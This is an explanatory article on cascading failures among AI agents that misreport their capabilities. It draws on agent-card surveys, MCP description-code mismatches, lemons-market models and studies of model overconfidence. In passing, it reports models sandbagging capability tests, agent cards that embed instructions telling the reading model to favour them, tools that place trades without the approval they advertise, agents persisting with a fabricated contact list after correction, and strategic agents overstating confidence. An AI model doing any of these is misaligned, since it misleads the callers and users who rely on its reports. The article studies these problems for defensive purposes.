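# Cascading failures among AI agents from misreported capabilities

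## How AI agents hand tasks to one another and how a skill gets misreported

An AI agent is a language model joined to tools and control code, so that it can take actions towards a goal as well as produce text. An agent can split a large job and pass parts of it to other agents. The caller is the agent that hands out a part and uses the result, and the provider is the agent that accepts the part and returns the result. A caller usually picks a provider by the skills it advertises, or by other parties' reports of how trustworthy it is. If the advertisement or report is wrong, the caller may build on bad work, and so may everyone who relies on the caller.

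Most organisations do not yet have agents that hand tasks to one another. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, and found that deliberately connected agents were still rare in mid-2026. The main exception was coding tools, in which an orchestrator (a caller that coordinates several agents) starts worker agents for parts of a programming job. Delegating to strangers' agents is riskier, and the evidence on it comes largely from models, simulations and small experiments.

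### One contract review, from start to finish

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) gives an invented but plausible example. A planning agent has to review a contract and splits the job into parts. One part is to summarise the indemnification clauses, which determine who must cover whose losses.

The planner first looks for help in a registry, a directory of available agents. Two technical standards support this search. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents from different makers communicate. Google introduced it in April 2025, according to *COALESCE* (2025), a paper on outsourcing between agents. Each agent publishes an agent card, a machine-readable file that lists its skills and address. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), from Anthropic, connects agents to tools through servers that list each tool's name, description, and input and output formats. Both standards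 specify how to make a request, but Mittal points out that neither has a field for how often the answer will be right.

The planner then chooses an agent whose card lists exactly the skill it needs, and assumes the card is accurate. It had other options. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposed framework from Google DeepMind, lists four: the agent can do the task itself, use a sub-agent whose abilities it fully knows, return to a provider that has earned its trust, or try a new one. An advertised skill matters most with a new provider, because the caller has little other information about it.

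The planner then sends the clauses with its instructions. Tomašev and colleagues describe delegation as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability as well as work. In a contract review, authority might mean access to a client's confidential documents, and accountability means having to answer for a mistake. Accountability is the hardest of these to transfer to software because, as Reid and colleagues observe, agents' identities are transient and the threat of dismissal or liability does not apply to them. An identifiable person or organisation therefore has to remain answerable for each agent.

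The provider may delegate in turn, creating a delegation chain. In a longer version of Mittal's example, agent A extracts the contract's obligations and hands the clause summaries to agent B, which asks agent C to resolve the cross-references. The planner may be unable to monitor C, since its agreement is with A and an agent in the middle may not disclose which agents it uses. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that each agent monitor the next one and pass a signed report back up the chain. That helps, but the planner then depends on A's and B's ability to judge other agents' work, a skill they could also misreport.

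In the simple version, a single provider returns a clean, well-organised summary after a few seconds. The summary is wrong because the provider runs on a small, cheap model that writes fluent legal prose but does not reliably track which party indemnifies which. The planner receives no error message or warning and copies the summary into the finished review. Anyone who negotiates from that review starts out mistaken about which party bears which liabilities.

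### The Contract Net and its truthful bidders

Long before language models, *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) described how networked computers, or nodes, could delegate tasks through bidding. A node with a task announces it, and idle nodes that suit the task send in bids. The announcing node awards the contract, and the winner reports back with the result. The winner can also split its task and award contracts for the parts, so the original scheme already allowed chains of delegation.

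Smith's example is a network of sensors that maps vehicle traffic. A task announcement specifies that bidders must have a sensor and be in a certain area. Each node checks for itself whether it qualifies, and its bid gives its position and a list of its sensors. If the node that wins the task breaks down, the node that assigned it can detect the failure and announce the task again. The protocol has no step for checking whether a bid is accurate.

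It hardly needed one, because whether a node has a sensor is a plain fact about its hardware, and all the nodes served the same system. In *Deals Among Rational Agents*, Rosenschein and Genesereth (1984) called the second condition the "benevolent agent assumption" and wrote that virtually all researchers in distributed AI had made it. Mittal adds that the tradition also assumed advertised competence was stable.

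Even a benevolent language-model agent can be wrong about its own abilities. *COALESCE* notes that the skills of language-model agents are often qualitative and that their execution is probabilistic, which makes bids hard to evaluate. *Agent Capability Negotiation and Binding Protocol (ACNBP)* (2025), which proposes a newer scheme, lists fixed capability descriptions and weak means of verifying them among the Contract Net's current limits. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still presents a version of the Contract Net for language models, in which a bid contains an estimated completion time, the resources required and the bidder's confidence. Such a bid relies on the agent's assessment of itself, whereas the nodes in Smith's design listed their sensors.

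### Four sources of misreporting

A provider's reliability is the probability that its result is correct on a given kind of task. It can vary a good deal within what looks like one skill, depending, for instance, on the length of a document or the field of law. Capability is misreported whenever a provider's stated reliability differs from its actual reliability, which can happen in four ways.

The provider may misreport a skill by honest mistake. Language models tend to overrate their own chance of success, and their abilities are uneven in ways that a short description hides. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Gradient Institute report, gives the example of an agent that summarises market trends flawlessly but cannot reliably read graphs. A card that advertised "financial analysis" for such an agent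 would be accurate for some reports and badly wrong for others.

A provider may also inflate its claims to win work. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated a caller choosing among ten providers whose true quality ranged from 0.45 to 0.95. Seven reported their quality almost exactly, and three overstated it by 0.35 to 0.45, enough to put their claims at the top. Over 100 tasks, a caller that always chose the provider with the highest claim got an average quality of 0.55. Picking at random gave 0.68, and picking by true quality, which was known in the simulation, gave 0.95.

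The result depends on how many providers inflate their scores and by how much. When Prakash varied these and the number of providers across 36 configurations, trusting the claims did worse than random choice in only 10 (28%), mostly where at least 30% of providers inflated substantially. With fewer or milder exaggerators, self-reported scores could still help. A small test with real Claude models gave a result in the same direction as the main simulation. The caller that trusted claims always chose a model instructed to answer in one or two sentences, and scored 8.90 out of 10, against 9.30 for random choice. But the test had only ten tasks, and always choosing the best model also scored 9.30, so it barely separated good providers from mediocre ones. Both experiments measure only the choice of provider, not how a poor result affects other agents' work.

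A provider may go beyond exaggeration and deliberately conceal what it does. Mittal cites security research on MCP servers that follow the protocol but behave differently from how they are advertised. A provider may also deliberately understate its abilities. Tomašev and colleagues point to experiments in which language models strategically underperformed on capability tests. This is a problem for any caller that relies on testing, because an agent may behave differently on the job than it did in the test.

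The last source of misreporting is drift, which occurs when a provider replaces the model behind its service but leaves the advertisement unchanged. A claim that was true can then become false, or understate the service's ability if the new model is better. Prakash notes that even independently confirmed scores go stale when a provider updates or fine-tunes its model. The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues advises retesting any agent after a software update. That is sound advice inside one organisation, but an outside caller can follow it only if it learns of the update.

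### From a false claim to a false result

A false claim about skill can occur without a false result, and vice versa. A provider that honestly states a reliability of 85% will still be wrong on 15% of its tasks, and one that greatly exaggerates its reliability will sometimes be right. Prakash's proposed protocol therefore records how a provider's skill was established separately from whether a particular output was checked.

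The false claim lets in false results in two ways. It steers work to a provider that is more likely to get it wrong, and it gives the caller a reason to check less. Tomašev and colleagues note that higher trust allows callers to put less effort into monitoring and verification. Where checking is easy, as with code that comes with good tests, a false claim may lead to little more than a second attempt. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend that callers keep splitting a task until each piece has a result that someone can verify. This is hard to do with the summary of indemnification clauses, because to check it properly the planner would have to read the clauses again, which is most of the work it was trying to hand off.

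Errors add up quickly along a chain. Suppose that three providers work in sequence, that each is right 85% of the time, and that the final answer is right only if all three are. The chance of that is

0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.61.

A caller that believed each provider's stated reliability of 95% would expect about 86% overall, and might reasonably decide that checks were not worth the money.

A check after each step that catches and repairs half the errors would cut each step's error rate from 15% to 7.5%, and the chain would be right 0.925³ ≈ 79% of the time. If the checks only stop the run with a warning, the chain still produces a correct answer in 61% of runs, while about 21% stop and about 18% deliver an unnoticed error.

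All these figures assume that the steps fail independently, which Mittal calls an idealisation. Agents built on similar models tend to fail on the same inputs. This helps a chain without checks a little, because the errors fall in the same runs and more runs have none (up to 85%, if the three steps always failed together). But it makes checks less effective, since a checker with the same weaknesses as the provider will catch fewer than half the errors, and perhaps very few.

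### When a failure becomes a cascade

A cascade is a failure that spreads because other parts of a system rely on the part that failed. Reid and colleagues describe the mechanism in the 2025 report with a hypothetical manufacturer. A forecasting agent reading a bar chart mistakes 10,500 units for 105,000. A procurement agent works out the materials for 105,000 units and places rush orders at premium prices. Its calculations are correct, and its only failing is that it did not question the forecast. A production-planning agent then receives the inflated forecast as well.

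A cascade differs from a run of unrelated mistakes because one failure causes the next. If the forecasting agent had read the chart correctly, the rush orders would never have gone out. If the procurement agent had also confused two suppliers, that would have been a separate failure, and correcting the forecast would not have fixed it. According to the Australian government report, a wrong output from a single agent working alone stays an isolated error, but among connected agents, the next one may accept it as valid input, often with broader consequences at each step. Several agents failing at once because they share a model is not a cascade either, since none of the failures caused another.

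Reid and colleagues name three conditions that make cascades more likely: agents pass each other free text, they share an underlying model, and no agent checks the final output against the user's original request. They recommend fixed formats for handovers as one of the most effective defences. A fixed format would expose a missing number, but it would accept 105,000 as a valid entry unless someone had also set a plausible range. It would also accept a summary that swaps the two parties to an indemnity.

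Errors can spread down a chain of agents through instructions as well as results. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations, where it means the range of orders a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. Current AI systems comply with nearly anything that does not trip a safety rule, so a small misunderstanding of what the user wanted can pass from one agent to the next without being questioned. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to stop and query ambiguous requests, but they have not tested how often such queries would catch a real error.

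The 2026 report also describes a real cascade. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat, OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts in mid-2025. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, looked for the list and created an empty file with a fitting name, which other agents took as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, even though people repeatedly told them that it did not exist. No agent had claimed a skill it lacked, so the episode is evidence only about how agents reuse a bad result. It shows that using models from different companies does not guarantee protection, and that agents can keep using a false result despite direct correction once they have begun to work from it.

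## Published agent cards: what they claim and what a false claim costs

In the contract review, the planner's only information about the clause summariser came from the summariser's agent card. Version 1.0 of the A2A protocol defines 14 fields for a card and requires the first eight. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) sorts the fields by whether they contain free text, meaning ordinary language that the caller's model reads when it chooses a provider.

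| Field | Required | Content | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| name | yes | name of the agent | yes |
| description | yes | general account of what the agent does | yes |
| supportedInterfaces | yes | where and how to reach the agent | no |
| version | yes | version number | no |
| capabilities | yes | technical features, such as streaming of output | no |
| defaultInputModes | yes | formats the agent accepts | no |
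| defaultOutputModes | yes | formats the agent returns | no |
| skills | yes | list of tasks the agent offers to do | yes |
| provider | no | organisation that publishes the card | yes |
| documentationUrl | no | link to documentation | no |
| securitySchemes | no | ways for a caller to prove its identity | no |
| securityRequirements | no | which of those ways the agent insists on | no |
| signatures | no | digital signatures on the card | no |
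| iconUrl | no | link to an icon | no |

Providers advertise their agents mostly in the card's skills field. Each skill has an identifier, a name and a description, and may have tags and sample requests. An orchestrator usually copies this text into its model's input, so the provider can use it to steer the model as well as to inform it.

A signature lets a caller confirm who published the card and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its claims are true. The maker of the clause summariser could sign its card in good faith, and the signature would be valid even though the agent confuses the two parties to an indemnity.

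### What 310 public cards contained

Providers publish their cards at a standard location on their web domains, so researchers can search for them. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues checked 36.1 million domains from the March 2026 index of the web archive Common Crawl and found 310 valid cards, about one per 116,000. The search would miss agents that companies list only in private registries or connect by hand, so it is a poor measure of how much companies use A2A internally.

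Two people independently labelled each of the 310 cards benign, suspicious or malicious. They agreed on 300 and settled the rest by discussion. In the end they labelled 282 benign, 27 suspicious and 1 malicious, so about 9% raised some concern. But they judged only the text and did not run the agents. A plainly worded card that lists a skill its agent lacks would count as benign, so the 9% is not an estimate of how many cards are false.

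The manipulations that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe fall into three broad groups. Some are meant to influence the choice of provider, through unsupported boasts or instructions to the model reading the card. Others misdescribe what the agent can do, and the rest are meant to hide content from automated checks. Manipulation can be hard to distinguish from ordinary marketing. The promotional text on one real card, for an agent that analyses cryptocurrencies, included an instruction to readers to make the agent their top recommendation.

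The same study tested how well nine language models could detect manipulated cards. On 260 artificial cards, all manipulated, the best model (GPT-5.5) caught 92.3% and the weakest (Mistral Nemo, a small open model) caught 25.8%. For cards with boasts meant to raise their ranking, detection rates ranged from 17% to 86%. In a second test, the researchers took 60 benign real cards and made ten manipulated versions of each. GPT-5.5 caught 97.0% of the 600 manipulated cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals (1.7%).

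Those rates sound good enough for a caller to reject flagged cards automatically. But suppose that 2% of all cards are manipulated. Of 10,000 cards, 200 would be manipulated and 9,800 would not. The judge would correctly flag 97% of the 200, or 194, and wrongly flag 1.7% of the 9,800, or about 167. The share of flagged cards that are really manipulated would be

194 / (194 + 167) ≈ 54%.

Nearly half of the rejected providers would have done nothing wrong.

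The real figure could well be worse, because one false alarm in 60 is very little evidence. On the full set of real cards, GPT-5.5 flagged 14 of the 282 benign ones (5.0%) and caught 25 of the 28 that were not benign (89.3%). At those rates, and again assuming 2% of cards are manipulated, only about 27% of flags would be correct. A caller with many providers to choose from might skip every flagged card and lose little. But honest providers would lose work, even though a person or a further test could clear many of them.

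### Descriptions that do not match the code

A judge that reads only an agent's card has nothing to check its claims against. For MCP tools with public source code, researchers can compare the description with what the code does. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, did this for 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers and found a mismatch in 9.93% of them. One tool was described as providing local weather forecasts but looked up exchange rates. Another was described as asking the user for approval before placing a trade, but it placed the trade without asking.

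Tools whose descriptions overstated what their code did were a prominent part of the problem. Many mismatches can arise without dishonesty, since a developer may change the code and forget to update the description. About 8% of servers accounted for 60% of the mismatches. A language model identified the mismatches, so the count includes its mistakes. Shi and colleagues examined individual cases to show how a mismatch could spoil an agent's work, but they did not measure how often this happens.

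This method would not have detected the problem with the clause summariser. The summariser's code presumably sends the clauses to a model and returns a summary, as advertised. The problem is the quality of the model's summaries, which reading the code would not reveal.

### How wording changes the choice

Exaggerated descriptions would win little work if callers' models discounted them. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* with pairs of identical tools. They took 258 requests from a benchmark of tool use, each with one tool that could answer it, and gave the model a second copy of that tool with an edited description. They ran every pair in both orders, which proved necessary because the order affected which tool the models used. With identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%.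 Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, never correctly used the second.

Adding one sentence that called a tool the most effective for the purpose and urged its use whenever possible made both models choose it far more often than the original. GPT-4.1 used the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 66.9% and 8.5%. Combining several edits raised the ratio of edited to original use to more than 11 to 1 for both models. Some edits worked on only one model. Mentioning a famous company or person, for example, increased GPT-4.1's use of a tool by 9% to 44% relative to the original but made almost no difference to Qwen2.5-7B's.

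Because the tools were identical, a biased choice did little harm. GPT-4.1 handled 78.9% of requests correctly when one tool had a boastful description, compared with 81.0% when both descriptions were the same. The experiment measures how easily a provider can win work by boasting, but not how much worse the work becomes when that provider is also the weaker one.

Good descriptions also attract requests. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, collected ten groups of five real MCP servers that did much the same job. In each group they rewrote one server's description to make it accurate, complete and clear, and left the other four alone. Over 1,000 requests, GPT-4o-mini chose the rewritten server 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from an even split. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the model chose the same servers before the rewrite, so the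 true gain could be larger or smaller than 52 percentage points.

The model cannot see a tool's code, so it can only favor descriptions that look accurate and useful, whether or not they are. This helps developers who invent details as well as those who document their tools carefully. Both experiments used models that developers have since replaced with much stronger ones, which may be harder to sway.

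### The market for lemons

Mittal argues that when agents can exaggerate without penalty, they can ruin a whole market as well as misdirect single tasks. The argument comes from the economist George Akerlof's 1970 account of the used-car trade. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one (a "lemon") will pay only the price of an average car. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, so the average quality drops and the price falls again.

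In Mittal's version, the hidden quality is a provider's reliability. A fraction λ of providers are good, with reliability r_H, and the rest are bad, with a lower reliability r_L. Each provider knows its own type, but callers see only the advertisement. A provider earns more when callers believe it is more reliable, and either type can make any claim at no cost.

Under these conditions no claim can separate the types. Suppose that one did, so that callers thought better of providers who made it. A bad provider could then copy the claim for free and earn as much as a good one. Every bad provider would do so, and the claim would stop carrying information. Callers would have to treat all providers as average, with reliability

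r_pool = λ r_H + (1 − λ) r_L.

With reliabilities of 0.92 and 0.55, and half the providers good, the average is 0.735.

Suppose a provider can become good by paying for a better model or more careful testing. It cannot prove the improvement, and a single provider is too small to change the average, so it earns the same as before and does not recover what it spent. No provider therefore invests, and reliability in the market falls to 0.55. Good providers may also leave if they can earn more elsewhere than callers pay for average work.

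Mittal illustrates this with a simulation that starts with half the providers good. When claims are free, reliability drops to 0.55 within a few rounds. When faking competence costs 1.5 times what it gains, reliability stays near 0.92. These numbers follow from values Mittal chose, including the two reliabilities and the way providers respond to incentives. The simulation uses no language models and measures no real system, so it cannot show how close any real market is to collapse.

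The callers in the model know that the average provider is right 55% of the time, and they trust and pay accordingly. As a result, good work goes unrewarded and useful trades never happen. A cascade, in which bad results slip unnoticed into other agents' work, requires callers to trust providers more than they should. The experiments on wording suggest that language models may do so, since a sceptical caller would have ignored a boast that anyone could add for free.

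The model also fits deliberate exaggeration better than honest error. Its proofs assume that each provider knows its type, but Mittal describes much overclaiming as sincere. A sincere but incompetent provider would not be deterred by the cost of faking because it would not think it was faking, though a good test could still expose it.

### Signalling and screening

Economists have two standard remedies that act before a purchase. In signalling, a good seller does something that a bad seller would find too expensive to copy. In screening, the buyer sets a test that separates good sellers from bad ones. Mittal's Trust Layer, a proposed set of additions above MCP and A2A, uses both, along with a reputation record.

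For signalling, a card would list an estimated reliability, the evidence for it, the service's model version, and an expiry date. For screening, a caller could include a task whose answer it already knows, or rely on an attestation, which is a signed report from an outside tester. Mittal wants attestations to include enough detail for others to repeat the test, so that callers need not simply trust the tester. A tester who colludes with a provider could still profit for a while, and repeating a test would expose invented results but not a biased choice of tasks.

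Screening works only if taking the test pays for good providers but not for bad ones. Let g be the extra income from being thought good rather than bad, and suppose passing the test costs a good provider c_H and a bad one c_H + c. Good providers will take the test if c_H is no more than g, and bad ones will stay away if c_H + c is more than g. For example, if being thought good is worth $10 and passing costs a good provider $2, it must cost a bad provider more than $10. Good providers then keep $8 of the extra income, so they will invest in quality only if that costs $8 or less.

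The two types of provider are fairly easy to tell apart if they take the test honestly. On a test of 20 independent tasks with known answers and a pass mark of 17, a provider with reliability 0.92 would pass about 93% of the time, and one with reliability 0.55 would pass about 0.5% of the time.

Making a test expensive to fake is harder. A provider that normally runs a cheap model could easily pass a 20-task test by sending those tasks to an expensive model, then go back to the cheap one for paying customers. It would pay only for 20 good answers, which might cost far less than the work it wins is worth. A caller can raise that cost by mixing test tasks with real ones, so that the provider has to do well on everything. The test tasks must then look like ordinary work, and for long legal documents someone would have to write them and establish the right answers.

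### Callers who can check results or come back

The collapse of investment assumes that reliability earns a provider more money only by changing what callers believe. Many callers can avoid this condition. For example, a caller that buys computer code can pay only when the code passes its tests. Over 100 tasks, a provider with reliability 0.92 then gets paid about 92 times and one with reliability 0.55 about 55 times, whatever their cards contain. Investment in reliability can therefore pay off without any credential. False claims still waste time, because the weaker provider needs an average of 1.8 attempts per success, compared with 1.1 for the stronger one, if attempts are independent. But the caller does not build on failed work unless its tests are too weak to detect the failures.

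Repeat business helps for a different reason. A provider that expects to deal with the same caller again has future income to lose. Mittal estimates the loss to an exaggerator as roughly

δ / (1 − δ) × p × g,

where g is again the gain per period, p is the chance in each period that the caller detects the exaggeration, and δ is how much the provider values the next period's income compared with this period's. If δ is 0.9, the loss comes to 9 × p × g. It exceeds the one-time gain g if the caller detects exaggeration in more than about 11% of periods. At a detection rate of 5% the loss is only 0.45g, and exaggeration still pays.

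Repeat dealing therefore increases the effect of whatever checking the caller does, but cannot replace it. It also depends on a lasting identity, because a provider that can return under a new name has little to lose.

The clause summary is close to the worst case because it is costly to check and a mistake might surface only years later, in a dispute. The lemons argument looks strong for one-off purchases of such work from strangers.

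The argument is much weaker for code with good tests, or for a supplier that a company has used for a year. A caller can also do the work itself, which limits its losses. A failing market might therefore show up as agents rarely hiring unfamiliar agents.

### Comparing claims with behaviour

AgentTrust, an open-source tool from the software company Red Hat, tests agents against their cards. According to Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026), the tool reads a card and writes three kinds of test request. For an agent that looks up current weather, it might ask for the weather in Paris, which the agent should answer, and ask it to schedule a meeting, which it should refuse. The third kind is close to the advertised skill but outside it, such as asking how much snow Boston had last winter.

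A language model then scores each reply for compliance with the card. If AgentTrust can access the agent's internal records, it also checks which tools the agent used, which can reveal behaviour that the reply doesn't show. For example, an agent might refuse a request after using a tool that its card does not cover. AgentTrust then reduces the agent's whole trust score to zero. An agent might also answer a question about today's weather from memory instead of looking it up.

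These checks test whether an agent stays within its advertised role, not how often it does the job correctly. The clause summariser would probably do well, because it accepts contract clauses, could easily refuse to book a flight, and need not use any undeclared tools. The scoring model might detect a wrong summary, but only if it interpreted the clauses more accurately than the summariser did, and Red Hat warns that the scoring model and the agent may share weaknesses. Red Hat gives no figures for how many violations the tool catches or how often it penalises a compliant agent.

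### From a false card to the final output

No published experiment appears to trace the effects of a false card from the choice of provider to the final output of a team of agents. The closest attempts each leave out a step.

*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested the choice of provider on its own by showing agents a genuine card among look-alikes that each differed from it in one small detail. With ten look-alikes, the agents chose a wrong card about 82% of the time on average, compared with 91% for random choice. In a separate test with three look-alikes, the error rate was 76%, compared with 75% for random choice. The results mostly show that agents struggle to tell near-copies apart, and they provide little evidence that false cards attract agents.

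Li and colleagues put an agent with an ordinary-looking card into a working team and had it fabricate its output. The team's score on normal tasks fell from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare and from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance. But the researchers placed the agent in the team themselves, so its card played no part in its selection. They also told it to invent everything, inflate numbers at least a hundredfold and label the output as fabricated. A weak but honest provider would make fewer and subtler mistakes, which might do less damage or be harder to notice. Multiplying the 82% by these losses would therefore not give a meaningful estimate of the harm from false cards.

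In *DecisionBench*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) connected the card to the final result, though without planting false claims. They gave 11 models three sets of tasks, let them delegate parts to one another, and varied what each model knew about its peers. They counted how often a model delegated to the peer with the best measured record on the relevant skill. Models that knew only their peers' names chose the best peer in 14.2% of delegations. The figure fell to 7.5% with cards that one person had compiled from developers' claims and public leaderboards. Cards based on measured results raised it to 20.8% when models received a summary in advance, and to 29.5% when they had to look up a card instead.

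This suggests that public claims can be worse than no description, even when nobody intends to deceive. The evidence is thin, because the 7.5% is only 17 of 227 delegations and one person chose the claims. The measured cards also had an advantage, because they contained the same success rates that Gao and colleagues used to define the best peer. Even with those rates, models still chose a peer other than the best one at least 70% of the time.

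The quality of the final results barely changed with any of the cards. On the set of general research tasks where models delegated most, the average score was 0.407 with names alone and 0.395 with the cards based on public claims, a difference that could easily be chance. Even on those tasks, models given only names delegated about 0.4 times per task, and they delegated only about once in 50 customer-service tasks, so the cards had few opportunities to help or harm the results, whether they were accurate or misleading.

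## Agents' reports of their own chance of success

An agent card describes a provider's skills in general, but a caller can also ask about a particular job. Before handing over the indemnification clauses, the planner could ask the summariser how likely it is to summarise them correctly. An accurate answer would be more useful than the card, because reliability varies from task to task. But the provider may misjudge its chances, or overstate them to get the job.

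### Predictions before, during and after the work

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident: its average predicted success was higher than its actual success rate. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the other two families showed no such trend.

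In a second experiment, researchers offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for one coding task, which it could accept or decline. Success earned $1 and failure cost $1. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model had a 50% chance of being able to solve the next one. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable tasks would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. Although the models could see the results of their earlier contracts, they kept predicting success rates above 50%. Some still became more cautious. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half, and its profits rose, while GPT-4.1 barely changed and roughly broke even. The main problem was the models' inflated estimates, because all of them made fairly rational decisions given what they predicted.

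In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues used 499 longer software repairs and asked the models to re-estimate their chance of success after every action. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models, became much less overconfident, although the researchers had expected estimates to improve as the models learned more about each problem. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident. A caller that asks for progress reports may therefore get increasingly reassuring ones from a provider that is about to fail.

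A caller could instead ask a second agent to judge the work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 difficult software problems, using the same model for the worker and the judge. Gemini 3 Pro solved 22% of the problems, but as the judge it gave the finished patches a 77% chance of being correct on average. The figures were 35% and 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and 27% and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5.

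Telling the reviewers to look for bugs reduced the overestimates by 13 to 15 percentage points. A caller that accepted every patch rated at least 70% likely to succeed would accept 72% of the failed patches after ordinary review, but 45% after a review that looked for bugs. Looking for bugs cost about twice as much as ordinary review.

Weaker models may also be worse at estimating their own chance of success. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) compared two small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, with the much larger GLM-5.2 on tasks done by typing commands into a computer terminal. On two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success by 13 and 15 percentage points, Tmax-9B by 22 and 24, and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

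On the easier benchmark, the three models succeeded about 73%, 55% and 42% of the time. Adding their overestimates to these rates gives average predictions of roughly 86%, 77% and 80%. A caller that relied on stated confidence would pick the best model but rank the worst one second.

### Harder tasks, similar predictions

Not all models are overconfident. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) asked six models to predict their success on 93 software repairs from SWE-bench Lite, an easier set than the one Kaddour and colleagues used. The models' average predictions ranged from 61% to 93%, and their success rates from 75% to 81%. Only Gemini 3 Pro was clearly overconfident, and several others were underconfident.

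The two studies tested some of the same or closely related models, and both asked for estimates before the work began:

| Model | Easier set: predicted | Easier set: achieved | Harder set: predicted | Harder set: achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77% | 81% | 64% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 81% | 99% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2 (Codex version on the harder set) | 63% | 81% | 70% | 35% |

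The studies used different prompts and tools, so small differences between their results mean little. But actual success rates fell by 46 to 59 percentage points on the harder set, while predicted success rates fell by 13 points for Claude and rose for the other two models. The predictions seem to have hardly reflected the added difficulty.

Developers have since released stronger versions of most of these models. A stronger model succeeds more often, which reduces overconfidence on the old tasks even if the model is no better at predicting its own success. Callers will probably respond by delegating harder tasks, where overconfidence could increase again.

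### Calibration and telling tasks apart

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. A well-calibrated provider that gives 100 tasks a 70% chance of success will complete about 70 of them. Discrimination is the ability to give higher estimates to tasks that will succeed than to tasks that will fail. A provider can have either without the other.

Suppose two providers each get half their tasks right. The first always states a 50% chance of success, so it is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish the tasks it will solve from those it will fail. The second states 95% for every task it will solve and 90% for every task it will fail, so it discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated. A caller that delegates only when the stated chance is above 60% would never use the first provider, and would miss all the tasks it could have done. It would give the second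 provider every task, and half the results would be wrong.

With a record of past results, the caller could learn that the second provider fails at tasks for which it reports a 90% chance of success. No correction would help with the first provider, because it reports the same chance for every task. A caller can therefore repair poor calibration much more easily than poor discrimination.

Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Most of the models that Barkan and colleagues tested did better than guessing. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, reviewers of finished patches scored only 0.51 to 0.58, and 100 tasks are too few to distinguish those scores from chance. A statistical correction reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's average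 calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But the correction leaves the order of the estimates unchanged, so the caller would know that about 35% of the patches worked and still have little idea which ones.

Poor self-knowledge can also decide who gets the work. Fradkin and Krishnan simulated auctions in which each model asked for the lowest price at which it expected to break even, with a $2 penalty for failure. If p is the model's predicted chance of success, and leaving aside the small cost of computation, that price is

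2 × (1 − p) / p.

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 both solved 81% of the tasks, but Gemini predicted a 93% chance of success on average, and GPT-5.2 predicted 63%. Those averages give prices of about $0.15 for Gemini and $1.16 for GPT-5.2. The buyer's maximum price was a random amount between $0 and $1. Gemini won 85% of its auctions and earned about 30 cents per task, while GPT-5.2 won 5% and earned less than one cent per task. A market like this would give most of its work to overconfident providers even if all of them reported honestly.

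Fradkin and Krishnan then told each model how it had done on other tasks and how far off its estimates had been. This lowered the average calibration error from 0.107 to 0.062, but average profits did not improve. They attribute the lack of improvement to the models still being poor at judging individual tasks.

### The Confidence Game

Better self-knowledge would not help a caller if the provider had a reason to hide what it knew. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who can do a task herself or delegate it to an AI agent. A completed task is worth r to her. Doing it herself always works and takes effort e. Delegating costs a fee c, which is less than e and which she pays whether or not the agent succeeds.

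If the agent succeeds with probability p, delegating is worth rp − c to her on average, and doing the task herself is worth r − e. She should delegate when

p > 1 − (e − c) / r.

With r = 10, e = 6 and c = 2, the threshold is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. At that probability, both choices are worth 4.

Only the agent knows p, its chance of success, and it reports either high or low confidence to the user. Some agents always report honestly, while others are strategic and care only about their fees. Agents also differ in ability, and the user cannot directly observe an agent's honesty or ability. She learns whether the agent succeeded only if she delegates the task to it. The game lasts two rounds, so a strategic agent has to weigh a fee now against the user's trust in the next round.

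Honest reporting by all agents cannot be an equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing strategy. If all agents were honest and the user knew it, she would attribute any failure after a confident report to bad luck. A strategic agent with a hard task could then report high confidence, collect the fee and lose no trust when it failed.

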